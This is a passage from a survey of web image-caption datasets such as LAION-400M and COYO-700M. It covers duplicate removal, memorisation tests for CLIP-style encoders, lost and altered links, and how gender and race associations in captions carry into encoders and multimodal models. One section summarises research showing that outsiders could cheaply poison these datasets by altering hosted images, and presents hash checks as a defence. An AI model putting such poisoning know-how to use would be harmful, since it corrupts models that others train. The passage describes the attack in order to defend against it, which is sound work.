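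Scale still helps once the captions are good, but it helps more with some tasks than others. When Zhang and colleagues increased their training set from 20 million to 100 million pairs, the average over the 15 tasks rose by only half a point, but accuracy at recognising landmarks, plants and the other subjects rose from 43.8% to 53.7%. That fits the Google DeepMind team's argument that scale helps with rare things.

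## Duplicates, memorised pairs and altered images

Copies matter even when each one is harmless, because repetition makes a pair easier to memorise. LAION's duplicate check misses a copy of a photo at a second address, and Kakao Brain's misses it too if the caption is different. The *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* notes that a single image address can come with several texts.

Perceptual hashes also work best on near-identical copies. *VL-Dedup* (2026), which proposes a way to find duplicates in image-text data, notes that comparing vectors from a trained network can also find cropped, rotated or recoloured copies. Schuhmann suggested a similar method for LAION-400M in 2021 but left users to apply it.

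### Counting the copies

The best-known count of duplicates is for LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) compressed the images' CLIP vectors so that one machine with 32 GB of memory could search them all in several days. They looked up each image's nearest neighbours and marked those with almost the same vector as duplicates. Across their searches, they found between 625 million and 682 million duplicates, which they round to about 700 million, or a third of the collection.

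Webster and colleagues put the precision at 91%, meaning that about one in eleven of the marked images was not a copy. However, they measured this against the uncompressed CLIP vectors, not human judgement. In a separate check of 10,000 images, 9,000 were near-duplicates according to those vectors, so a method that called every image a duplicate would have scored 90%. They acknowledge this imbalance and expect their method to miss some copies too. The total is therefore a rough estimate, but *VL-Dedup* cited it in November 2026.

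LAION-400M used the same kind of duplicate check, so it may well have a similar share of copies, which would be 120 to 140 million. COYO-700M probably has a smaller share because of its hash check. Counting repeats among its published hashes would test this.

### SemDeDup

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) described a four-step method for removing copies that simple checks miss. They tested it on 440 million pairs that earlier researchers had selected from LAION-2B.

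1. Embed: CLIP turns every image into a vector. The method ignores the captions.
2. Cluster: a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into 50,000 groups of similar images.
3. Compare: the program computes the cosine similarity of every two images in the same group, and treats them as duplicates if it is above a chosen threshold.
4. Drop: from each set of duplicates, the program keeps the image least similar to the group's centre and removes the rest.

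Clustering the images makes the search for copies practical. Comparing every image with every other would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons, while comparing only within groups takes about 4 trillion if the groups are the same size. The whole procedure used about 1% as much computing as training the model. It can miss copies that land in different groups, but using 10,000 or 70,000 groups instead made little difference to the results.

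The threshold matters much more, because it decides what counts as a copy.

| Similarity needed to count as duplicates | Images kept |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 79.6% |
| 0.97 | 72.1% |
| 0.93 | 63.4% |
| 0.876 | 49.9% |

At a threshold of 0.999, the method removes a fifth of the images, nearly all of which must be true copies. Removing half requires a threshold loose enough to include images that are merely similar. Abbas and colleagues give the example of photos of two golden retrievers in different parks, from which a model learns much the same thing.

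They then trained CLIP models on all the pairs and on the half that remained. Each model in the first two rows made 32 passes over its data, so training on the smaller set took half as many steps.

| Data | Training steps | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 24 tasks | Average over 6 tests with unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 68.74% | 54.12% | 55.94% |
| Half | 50% | 68.27% | 54.59% | 55.87% |
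| Half | 75% | 69.21% | 55.07% | 56.36% |

Training on half the data worked about as well as training on all of it, and slightly better with some extra training. Removing pairs at random hurt performance much more. Accuracy on some tests changed much more than the average. With 63% of the pairs, it rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits and fell by 6.4 on satellite photos.

The selected pairs were cleaner than LAION's usual data, so the team repeated the test on 233 million pairs from LAION-400M and got similar results. Large developers have also adopted the method. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using it on training videos, partly to reduce memorisation, and removing about 30% of the data. The method could also change which people appear most often in a model's training data. *FairDeDup* examines how this kind of removal affects social bias and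 proposes a modified version of the method.

Some images were heavily duplicated, and one group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. In 32 passes over the data, a model would train on that flag almost ten million times, compared with 32 times for a photo that appears once. The same repetition could lead a model to memorise a private photo that went viral, which would be a more serious problem than memorising a flag.

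### Testing an image encoder for memorisation

An image encoder produces only vectors, so researchers cannot prompt it to reproduce its training data. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, tested for memorisation indirectly. They trained two CLIP models on separate sets of pairs, so each pair was in only one model's training data. For each caption tested, they used both models to find the closest images in a third set, which neither model had trained on. They then used an object detector to list the objects in those images.

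One of their training photos has the caption "Several kitchen workers making dishes in commercial kitchen". The photo also shows a ketchup bottle and a soda can, which the caption leaves out. Both models should find kitchens. If the model that trained on the photo finds noticeably more kitchens with ketchup bottles and soda cans, it has kept details of that photo.

The score for a whole model is the share of pairs for which the model that had seen the pair was more precise about the objects than the model that had not, minus the share for which it was less precise. If it was more precise on 40% of pairs and less precise on 31%, the score would be 9 points. Without memorisation, the score would be zero.

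For models trained on 10 million pairs from a filtered version of LAION, the gap was 9.1 points. It shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but didn't disappear. Memorisation was also very uneven. For a small number of pairs, the two models differed by more than 30 points in how accurately they recovered the objects.

The gap grew with the number of passes over the data. It reached 9.1 points after 200 passes, far more than the 32 that are usual for CLIP models, and was smaller but still present after 20. This suggests that 9.1 points is too high an estimate for most real models. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later adapted the test so that it needs no retraining, and found that released open models generally memorise less overall than similar models trained on part of the same data.

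Neither result rules out heavy memorisation of images with thousands of copies. Jayaraman and colleagues removed duplicates before testing, because a copy in the third set would exaggerate memorisation and a copy in the other model's training data would hide it. A thousand copies of a photo ought to have roughly the same effect as a thousand extra passes over it, but the test didn't measure this directly.

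The effect probably also depends on the captions. When the researchers hid a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training, the gap fell from 9.1 to 3.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Repeated photos are therefore probably more harmful when their captions also match, and Kakao Brain's check removes those copies.

### Wrong captions and the text encoder

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, criticise the déjà vu test for depending on an object detector and a suitable third set of images. They measure memorisation from the similarity scores themselves. Write s for cosine similarity. A model's alignment on a pair is

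A = s(image, caption) − average s(image, other captions) − average s(other images, caption)

and memorisation is A for a model that trained on the pair minus A for one that did not. An easy pair, such as a clear photo of a dog with the caption "dog", has high alignment in both models, so the difference is small.

Researchers trained models on COCO and deliberately gave 500 photos wrong or imprecise captions. Those pairs scored 0.586 for memorisation, against 0.440 for correctly captioned ones. This makes sense because a model can use general knowledge to match a dog photo with a caption about a dog, but can match it with a caption about a shop's spring sale only by remembering that pair. The scores themselves would be different for LAION-400M, because COCO is tiny by comparison and the models made 100 passes over it.

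They also found that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder. This is somewhat reassuring, because language models usually reuse only the image encoder. *MultiMem* (2026) extends the measure to models that also process audio and video.

### What a generator can copy and a language model can't

Image generators can reproduce training pictures almost exactly. Webster and colleagues cite earlier work that generated nearly 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION data, and found 94 copies of training pictures. They searched more efficiently by starting with the most duplicated images in LAION-2B. They took a hundred of these and generated nine pictures from each one's original caption.

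Among these few hundred pictures they found many exact copies. One caption about Sylvester Stallone produced the same training photo from every random starting point they used. The model did not copy other images that had just as many duplicates in the training data, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation. The team suspects that unusual captions, and how much the captions vary between duplicates, also affect copying.

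A language model that answers only in text could at most reveal captions, names or other text it learned alongside an image. COYO-700M limits each text to ten appearances, which reduces the risk for captions, but LAION-400M has no such limit.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well a multimodal language model remembers names. They invented 100 people and generated 100 training pictures and 100 written descriptions of each. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 to name the people, using only the pictures or only the descriptions, and tested it with a new picture and a new description.

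A model that had learned someone's name from pictures could often name them from a description, though less reliably than from a new picture. Transfer from descriptions to pictures was weaker. Larger versions of Gemma recalled more names from both pictures and descriptions. Names were also hard to remove in the format the model hadn't originally learned them from.

When the team trained on a single picture of each person repeatedly, accuracy on new pictures stopped improving after about 25 passes and then fell. When they used a different picture in each pass, the model reached high accuracy without that decline. A strict duplicate filter therefore removes identical copies of a photo but leaves in the varied photos a model needs to learn to recognise someone, such as a hundred different photos of the same woman with her name in the captions.

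The experiment shows that this kind of memorisation is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers trained the model specifically to name 100 people, whereas a private person in a web collection is one among many millions. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) shows that multimodal models can also memorise private content unrelated to the task they are learning, but it too used invented data and fine-tuning.

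No one seems to have directly tested whether language models trained on web captions memorise them. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety benchmark for multimodal models, checks for memorised training data only in image generators. For models that answer in text, it tests whether they can infer private details from a user's photo, which is a different risk. A direct test would give a model like Kosmos-1 an image and the first few words of its caption, and check whether the model completes captions from its training data better than similar captions it has never seen.

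### Lost links

Both collections distribute links to images, some of which have since disappeared. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022, about a year after its release. The copy had 375,689,394 pairs, or 90.7% of the original.

Abbas and colleagues, whose paper appeared only six months after that download, could collect just 233 million pairs, about 56%. They blame broken links, but those can hardly explain the whole shortfall, since *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found only about 10% of links dead in a sample from LAION-5B. Slow connections or websites that block bulk downloads might account for some of the difference. These two copies of LAION-400M differ by more than 140 million pairs.

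The lost images do not seem very different from the rest. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared a thousand images that failed to download with a thousand that succeeded, in a similar web collection called CommonPool. The missing images were on average slightly larger, had slightly more faces and matched their captions slightly better. Deleting an image leaves its caption in the index, so if someone takes down a scan of their passport, later users will not get the scan but will still get any name or number in the alt text.

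Some dead links return a picture instead of an error. Abbas and colleagues found about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon in their data. Most of these icons probably replaced the original images after LAION ran its CLIP filter, since such an icon would rarely have matched its caption well enough to pass. Each replacement leaves a good caption attached to a useless picture.

### Changed images and stored hashes

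*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M's original CLIP vectors with those of images downloaded in April and August 2022. By a strict measure (a similarity below 0.99), 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, more than 40% of the collection. Most of the changes were probably trivial, such as a website resizing its photos. The count rose by only 8 million in four months, so differences in how LAION and the paper's team processed the images may explain much of the April figure.

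Carlini and colleagues also showed that outsiders could cheaply alter a small share of the images in LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They found no sign that anyone had done this to LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of its 5.6 million web domains.

As a defence, the researchers recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, an exact fingerprint like those LAION used to find illegal files. The download program then hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. They told the maintainers of ten datasets about the problem, and six adopted the check. The researchers also added support for it to the most popular download program.

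Checking exact hashes would also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and this could remove a large part of LAION-400M. It is also too late to add the hashes, because nobody saved the original files. Users could compare their downloads with LAION's original CLIP vectors, which would catch "Image not found" icons but might miss a deliberate change.

COYO-700M's perceptual hashes still match after an image is resized, and they would reveal most replaced images. They offer less protection against a deliberate attacker, who could alter a picture without changing its hash. No kind of hash helps if the image was already bad when the dataset's creators first downloaded it.

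Storing the images themselves would solve the problem of altered images and dead links, and would let researchers compare models trained on exactly the same data. LAION made a full copy at reduced size, but only for internal use. A public copy would also keep any photos that their owners have since deleted from the web.

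## Whether associations in the data reach the image encoder

Researchers knew by 2021 that CLIP matched some groups of people with demeaning words more readily than others. They couldn't trace this to CLIP's training pairs, because neither OpenAI's pairs nor LAION-400M had labels for the people pictured. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues labelled about 200 million people in LAION-400M, then checked whether words that appear mostly with men in the data are also more closely associated with men in encoders trained on it.

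### Labelling 200 million people

The object detector YOLO11 drew boxes around 267 or 277 million people (the paper gives both figures). The team set a low threshold for accepting a box so that they would miss few people. One annotator checked 200 images and found correct boxes in 82.5%, a box around something other than a person in 10%, and a person without a box in 7.5%. The team then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable on such small crops. That left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images, or 29% of the images in their copy of the dataset.

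For gender, three multimodal language models sorted 3 million of the crops into "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear". The team kept 100,000 crops, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used them to fine-tune a smaller classifier that labelled the rest. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the crops held back for testing, but these were the easy cases, because most crops on which the models disagreed were left out of the test. On two datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%.

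Race was harder to label. The team used seven categories and searched the alt text for candidates. For example, if a caption contained "India", the people in the picture became candidates for "South Asian". A crop entered the training set only if all three models gave it the label suggested by the caption. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The labels are classifications based on appearance, which may differ from how people describe their own race or gender.

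Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On race, kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans and 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier was about as reliable as a second person, though neither was very reliable. On gender, the classifier never confused men with women in this sample, although it sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

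That guessing could distort the comparison with CLIP. The classifier is built on SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP that also learned from web image-caption pairs. If the classifier labels a half-hidden figure in an apron as a woman, and CLIP also associates aprons with women, the data and the encoder will appear to agree even if the figure is a man. The classifier's labels closely match human gender labels, which suggests that this happens too rarely to explain much of the result.

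### Crime words and the people beside them

Men make up about 42% of the labelled people and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% are White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half have no clear race label. The classifier wrongly labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did others, so their real share is probably higher. The team found a similar make-up in CC12M, another collection of web images with alt text. COYO-700M also comes from web alt text, so it may well have a similar make-up, but these labels don't cover it.

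An encoder could learn to treat men as the default person just because the data contains more pictures of them, but to associate men with crime it would need captions that connect the two. The team searched the alt text for 63 crime words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect", and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection.

| Group, as perceived by the classifier | Change in share beside crime words |
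|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern appear beside crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. Men are already about 55% of the people with a definite gender label, so a relative increase of 57% would raise their share to roughly 85%.

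The word list is crude. It includes "battery", which must match many phone accessories, and "assassin", which probably matches video games. Even in a real crime story, the person in the photo may be the judge, the victim or a police officer. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of how web pages portray people. These mismatches matter less for what an encoder learns, because an encoder trained on a judge's portrait captioned with "conviction" still learns to link that face with the word.

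The general tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those beside pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. But when the team ran the hate classifier from Birhane and colleagues' 2023 audit on the full collection, hateful captions were more common beside women, and many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic. The classifier's makers trained it partly to find misogyny, which biases the comparison, but it is plausible that the captions connect men with crime and women with sex.

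Girrbach and colleagues also had a model write a new description of every labelled person. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the new descriptions contained a crime word, but the rate was still nearly three times as high for men as for women. It was twice as high for people perceived as Middle Eastern as for White people, compared with roughly four times as high in the alt text. New captions therefore seem to weaken the association without removing it. Part of what remains must come from the pictures, since pictures of people perceived as Middle Eastern more often show soldiers and weapons.

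### One occupation in the data and in the encoder

To compare the collection with an encoder, the researchers gave each word two scores. The data score is the share of women among the captioned pictures that show only women or only men. The encoder score is

d = (average similarity to photos of women − average similarity to photos of men) / standard deviation

where "similarity" is the cosine similarity between the word and a photo, and the standard deviation is taken over all the photos. A positive score means that the word leans towards women, and a negative one means that it leans towards men.

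Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 captions contain the word "florist". The method ignores the 6,000 whose pictures show a bouquet, a shop front or a mixed group. Of the other 4,000 pictures, 3,000 show only women and 1,000 show only men, so the data score is 75%.

For the encoder score, the researchers use a fixed set of photos of men and women, whatever their jobs. Suppose the word "florist" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the photos of women and 0.22 to the photos of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d = (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.02 = 1.0. Nothing in the photos suggests flowers, so the difference comes from the encoder associating "florist" with gender, or with things that go with gender, such as hair and clothes.

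The team scored 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, including "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appears in at least 100 captions. They plotted the encoder scores against the data scores and drew the best straight line through the points. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̂ is the line's prediction for a word, d̄ is the average score, and the sums run over all the words. An R² of 1 means that every word lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than giving every word the average.

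For a ViT-B/32 encoder trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 on test photos from the same dataset, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other sets of photos. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The team also generated 100 pictures for each word with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and used the share of women in those pictures as the model's score. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

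These relationships are strong by the standards of research on social stereotypes. How often a word appears beside women in LAION-400M predicts fairly well whether the encoder associates that word more with women or with men, and how strongly. Before this work, critics of the dataset could show that the data and the models were both biased, but not whether the two biases were closely related.

### What the 60–70% figure means

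Girrbach and colleagues summarize these fits by saying that the data linearly predict 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This figure is an R², which measures how well the line accounts for differences between words and doesn't measure how biased the model is overall. It therefore doesn't mean that the data cause about two thirds of the bias and that something else causes the rest.

If training pushed every word half a point towards men, "florist" would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and a perfectly balanced word would fall from 0 to −0.5. R² would not change, because the best-fit line would move down with the points. R² would also stay the same if training doubled every score, so a model could greatly exaggerate the stereotypes in its data and still get an R² of 0.7.

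Words that appear about equally with men and women in the data tend to lean towards men in CLIP, and the words most skewed towards men in the data lean further that way than a linear fit predicts. Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for many words that appear mostly beside women in the data.

Some of the other 30–40% must be noise rather than something the model adds by itself. A word with 100 captions may have only 30 pictures that count towards its data score, and a share based on 30 pictures can easily be 9 points off. Some may also come indirectly from the data. If "bouquet" usually appears beside women, and "florist" often appears near "bouquet", the encoder could connect florists with women even if the captions with "florist" were balanced. The team did not measure this. They did try fitting curves, which improved R² by only one to three points.

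The fit was weaker with a second word list, which includes adjectives and other general words. It was also weak among crime words alone. Of the 59 crime words tested, all but "felony" lean male in both the data and the encoder, but how strongly a word leans male in the data is a poor predictor of how strongly it does so in the encoder. The team attributes the weak fit to the small number of words. The words' similarity in the data probably also contributes, because it leaves little variation to predict.

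The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the tested words with people who weren't White. There is therefore no word-by-word evidence that an encoder learned the largest skew in the data, the one between crime words and people perceived as Middle Eastern. An encoder may well have learned it, since the loss doesn't treat gender differently from other attributes, but the 60–70% figure doesn't measure this.

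The fits also can't show that LAION-400M in particular is responsible. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet word counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. This is probably because florists are mostly women in any large sample of the web, so counts from one sample can predict bias learned from another. Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on OpenAI's own image-caption pairs. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) names CLIP as one source of the difference in bias between LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion's images.

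OpenAI's CLIP may also have affected the associations in LAION-400M, because LAION used it to filter the image-caption pairs. If CLIP matched "florist" slightly better with women, a larger share of photos of female florists than of male florists would have passed the filter. An encoder trained on the filtered pairs would still inherit the association from the data, but the association would come from both CLIP and the web.

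### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

The Google DeepMind team found that scaling up to 100 billion pairs did not change its measures of gender and occupation bias. But in 2024, Birhane and colleagues compared encoders trained on LAION-400M with encoders trained on LAION-2B-en and found large changes in both directions.

The test used the Chicago Face Database, which has photos of 597 people who consented, were paid, and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. Each encoder matched each face with one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The table shows how often each encoder chose "criminal", with results for training on LAION-400M first and LAION-2B-en second.

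| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
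| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

In the two smaller encoders, which have about 150 million parameters each, more data made the label less common for every group except White women on ViT-B/16. In ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters, more data made it more common for every group. The paper reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men, but these are percentage points. The rate for Black men became more than six times as high.

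The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was a senior adviser, announced the study by saying that larger training datasets make models more likely to label people of colour as criminals. That is true of one of the three designs that had versions trained on both collections. The study covers 14 trained models, but many are near-identical versions of the same encoder, so the finding about "larger models" rests on ViT-L/14 alone. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* isn't independent support for it. Its figures for Black women, 21.2% rising to 41.3%, match those for ViT-L/14 in the later paper, so it appears to describe the same comparison.

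When ViT-L/14 was trained on LAION-2B-en instead of LAION-400M, the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 for Latino men, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in "criminal". Their "human being" share hardly changed, and most Black men received an accusatory label from both versions of the encoder. The "human being" share fell most for White women, by 56 points, and rose by 50 points for Asian men.

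Some of the improvement in the small encoders is just as doubtful. For Black women, ViT-B/32 chose "criminal" 69 points less often but "suspicious person" 62 points more often. The results for ViT-B/16 are more encouraging. It chose "human being" 31 points more often for Black men and over 50 points more often for Latino and White men.

Absolute rates like 77% probably depend a lot on how the test was designed. A plain, unsmiling, front-on portrait looks rather like a police photo, and police photos on the web tend to have crime words in their captions. "Human being" is also an odd caption for a portrait, so few encoders are likely to have seen it often in training. Neither point explains why Black men get the "criminal" label so much more often than Asian men in the same T-shirt. Birhane and colleagues consider the exact rates less important than the fact that they followed the standard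 example code at every step and still got harmful results.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also compared encoders trained on the two LAION collections, using ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. They tested the encoders on about 11,000 face portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes from PATA. They measured how often each encoder applied labels related to crime, being cold or unfriendly, and lacking drive or competence. Their main measure, Max Skew, is the relative gap between the rates for two groups. If an encoder labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5.

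They write that every measure got worse for the LAION models as the data grew, but in their results table the skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, which is close to what chance would give. The comparisons cover two encoders, two sets of pictures, three kinds of label, and either gender or race.

The crime labels show a clearer pattern for race, and it partly agrees with the 2024 study.

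| Racial skew in crime labels | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 2.18 | 4.64 |
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 0.69 | 1.34 |

The skew rose on both sets of pictures for the large encoder, but for the small encoder it rose on one set and fell on the other. The skew is a ratio, so it is unstable when the rates are low. ViT-L/14 gave a crime label to only about 3% of FairFace portraits, whichever collection it was trained on. If it gives that label to 1% of one group and 5% of another, the skew is 4, and a handful of portraits can change it a lot.

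That 3% is also a reason to be cautious about the 2024 figures. ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B classified 77% of Black men as criminals in one test and gave crime labels to 3% of all faces in the other, but the two tests used different photos and different lists of labels. To find out how often an encoder will give people insulting labels, a developer has to test it with the product's own labels and pictures.

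More data could still strengthen some rare associations without changing how common they are, by giving the encoder enough examples to learn them. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) report something similar in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, which studies the snap judgements people make from faces, such as whether a stranger looks trustworthy. CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler biases, and their overall pattern of judgements was closer to the human one. On this account, scale adds faint stereotypes but has little effect on strong ones, which models already learn from a small dataset.

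### Evidence that the data are the cause

Comparing different collections of the same size is more informative than comparing different sizes of the same collection. Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, with the open version trained on LAION-400M, which uses the same designs and the same loss. The two have clearly different biases. They say in the abstract that LAION's data improve gender fairness, but in a later section that the data make it worse. In the results table, gender skew was higher with LAION-400M in 8 of 12 comparisons, which supports the later section. On race, neither collection was consistently worse.

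In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of dataset predicts a model's bias. This makes it unlikely that stereotypes are simply a by-product of the contrastive loss, which would give similar results whatever the data. But different teams built these models for their own purposes, and may have varied the batch size or training time along with the dataset, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the data.

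To show that a problem in the data causes one in the encoder, researchers have to change the data and train again. Lin and colleagues did this for captions that copy the text in an image, which is why the evidence on that fault is so strong. For social associations, the closest study is *CLIP The Bias*, a 2024 paper by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues on the effects of balancing CLIP's training data. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against a general preference for one group, but was less effective against associations between a group and a particular idea, such as an occupation. This is direct evidence that the data affects the encoder's bias, though Girrbach and colleagues measured the kind of bias that was harder to reduce.

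Their labels would make a similar test possible on LAION-400M itself. In the invented example, a researcher could remove 2,000 of the 3,000 pictures of female florists, leaving 1,000 of each gender. The researcher would do the same for a few hundred other randomly chosen words, replace the removed pairs with unrelated ones, and train one encoder on the altered collection and one on the original. If co-occurrence is the cause, "florist" should drop from 1.0 to near the score of other balanced words, while unaltered words should keep about the same scores. If "florist" hardly moved, the association would have to come from related words, such as "bouquet", and balancing one word at a time would achieve little.

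## Whether the encoder's problems reach the language model

Users of a multimodal language model see only its text, which depends on the connector, the language model and any later training as well as the image encoder's vectors. An encoder could associate "florist" with women, and the finished model might still be right every time it describes a man arranging flowers.

Theory gives some reason to expect bias transfer. Ramos and colleagues cite proofs that fairer representations lead to fairer results in later tasks, but experiments have mostly found no clear pattern. Steed and colleagues (2022) reported that reducing a text model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) tested models that take both images and text, in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*. According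 to the summary of their results in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), a model's bias before fine-tuning did not consistently predict its bias afterwards, yet gender-neutral pre-training reduced the gaps between groups.

Those two results can both be true, because a correlation compares models with one another. If all the models had about the same bias before fine-tuning, the small differences between them would predict very little, but removing the shared bias could still help. The largest study of CLIP encoders has the same limitation.

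### Ten encoders with one language model

Ramos and colleagues started from 29 CLIP models that Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) had trained for *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. The models vary in size, amount of LAION training data and length of training. Ramos and colleagues kept ten with accuracies between 60% and 65%, so that differences in bias would not simply reflect differences in ability. This precaution makes sense because Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found that better-performing CLIP models often have more bias, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

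Exactly ten of the 29 models in Cherti and colleagues' results score between 60% and 65% on ImageNet, so these are very likely the ten.

| Encoder | Collection | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-80M | 13 billion | 60.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-80M | 3 billion | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-80M | 34 billion | 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 3 billion | 61.8% |
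| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 13 billion | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 3 billion | 62.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 13 billion | 63.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-80M | 13 billion | 64.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 34 billion | 64.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-80M | 34 billion | 64.8% |

LAION-80M is a subset of LAION-400M, so eight of the ten encoders were trained on LAION-400M or part of it. The other two were trained on LAION-2B, and none used COYO-700M. Cherti and colleagues trained an encoder on 400 million random pairs from LAION-2B. It scored 63.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for the same design trained on LAION-400M. They treat the two collections as samples of different sizes from the same source.

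The encoders therefore differ mainly in size and in how many times they were trained on each pair, from about once to more than 400 times. But Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found that the choice of dataset predicts an encoder's bias better than the encoder's design or size does. Ramos and colleagues looked for effects of differences in bias among encoders all trained on much the same data.

They joined each encoder to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, through a two-layer connector. They trained only this connector, first on 558,000 captioned images from LAION and two other collections, then on questions and answers about images. They used the same data and settings for all ten encoders, so any difference between the finished models should come from the encoder or from random variation in training.

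The team measured two kinds of bias before and after this training.

| Kind of bias | Test of the encoder | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance between groups | Finding the right caption for a picture | Answering questions and writing captions |
| Stereotyped associations | Choosing faces to match a description | Choice of answers and wording of captions |

For unequal performance, write pₐ for group a's share of the total score and K for the number of groups. The bias is

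D = Σₐ pₐ ln(K pₐ)

which is 0 when every group has the same score. Suppose an encoder finds the right caption for 60% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 50% of pictures of darker-skinned people. The shares are 0.545 and 0.455, and D is 0.004.

To measure stereotypes in the encoder, the team took the 1,000 faces closest to a description that doesn't mention gender, race or age. They divided the most over-represented group's share of those faces by its share of all the faces, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio. If men make up 70% of the faces for "a smart person" and half of the full set, the score is ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34.

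The two tests of the finished model compare its output with human answers and captions. One measures whether the model's answers link a group with particular things more strongly than the correct answers do. The other measures whether classifiers trained to guess a group, such as women, from a caption are more accurate on the model's captions than on human ones.

Combining these measures with attributes such as gender and skin tone gave 28 rank correlations between an encoder's bias and its finished model's bias. Most were weak, and none was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), but it compared the encoder's bias by ethnicity with the finished model's bias by skin tone, which are different attributes.

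Ramos and colleagues then checked whether each gap favored the same group in the encoder and the finished model. For example, if an encoder is better at finding captions for pictures of men, the finished model might also answer questions about men more accurately. They found that the finished model's gaps did not consistently favor the same group as the encoder's, or the opposite group.

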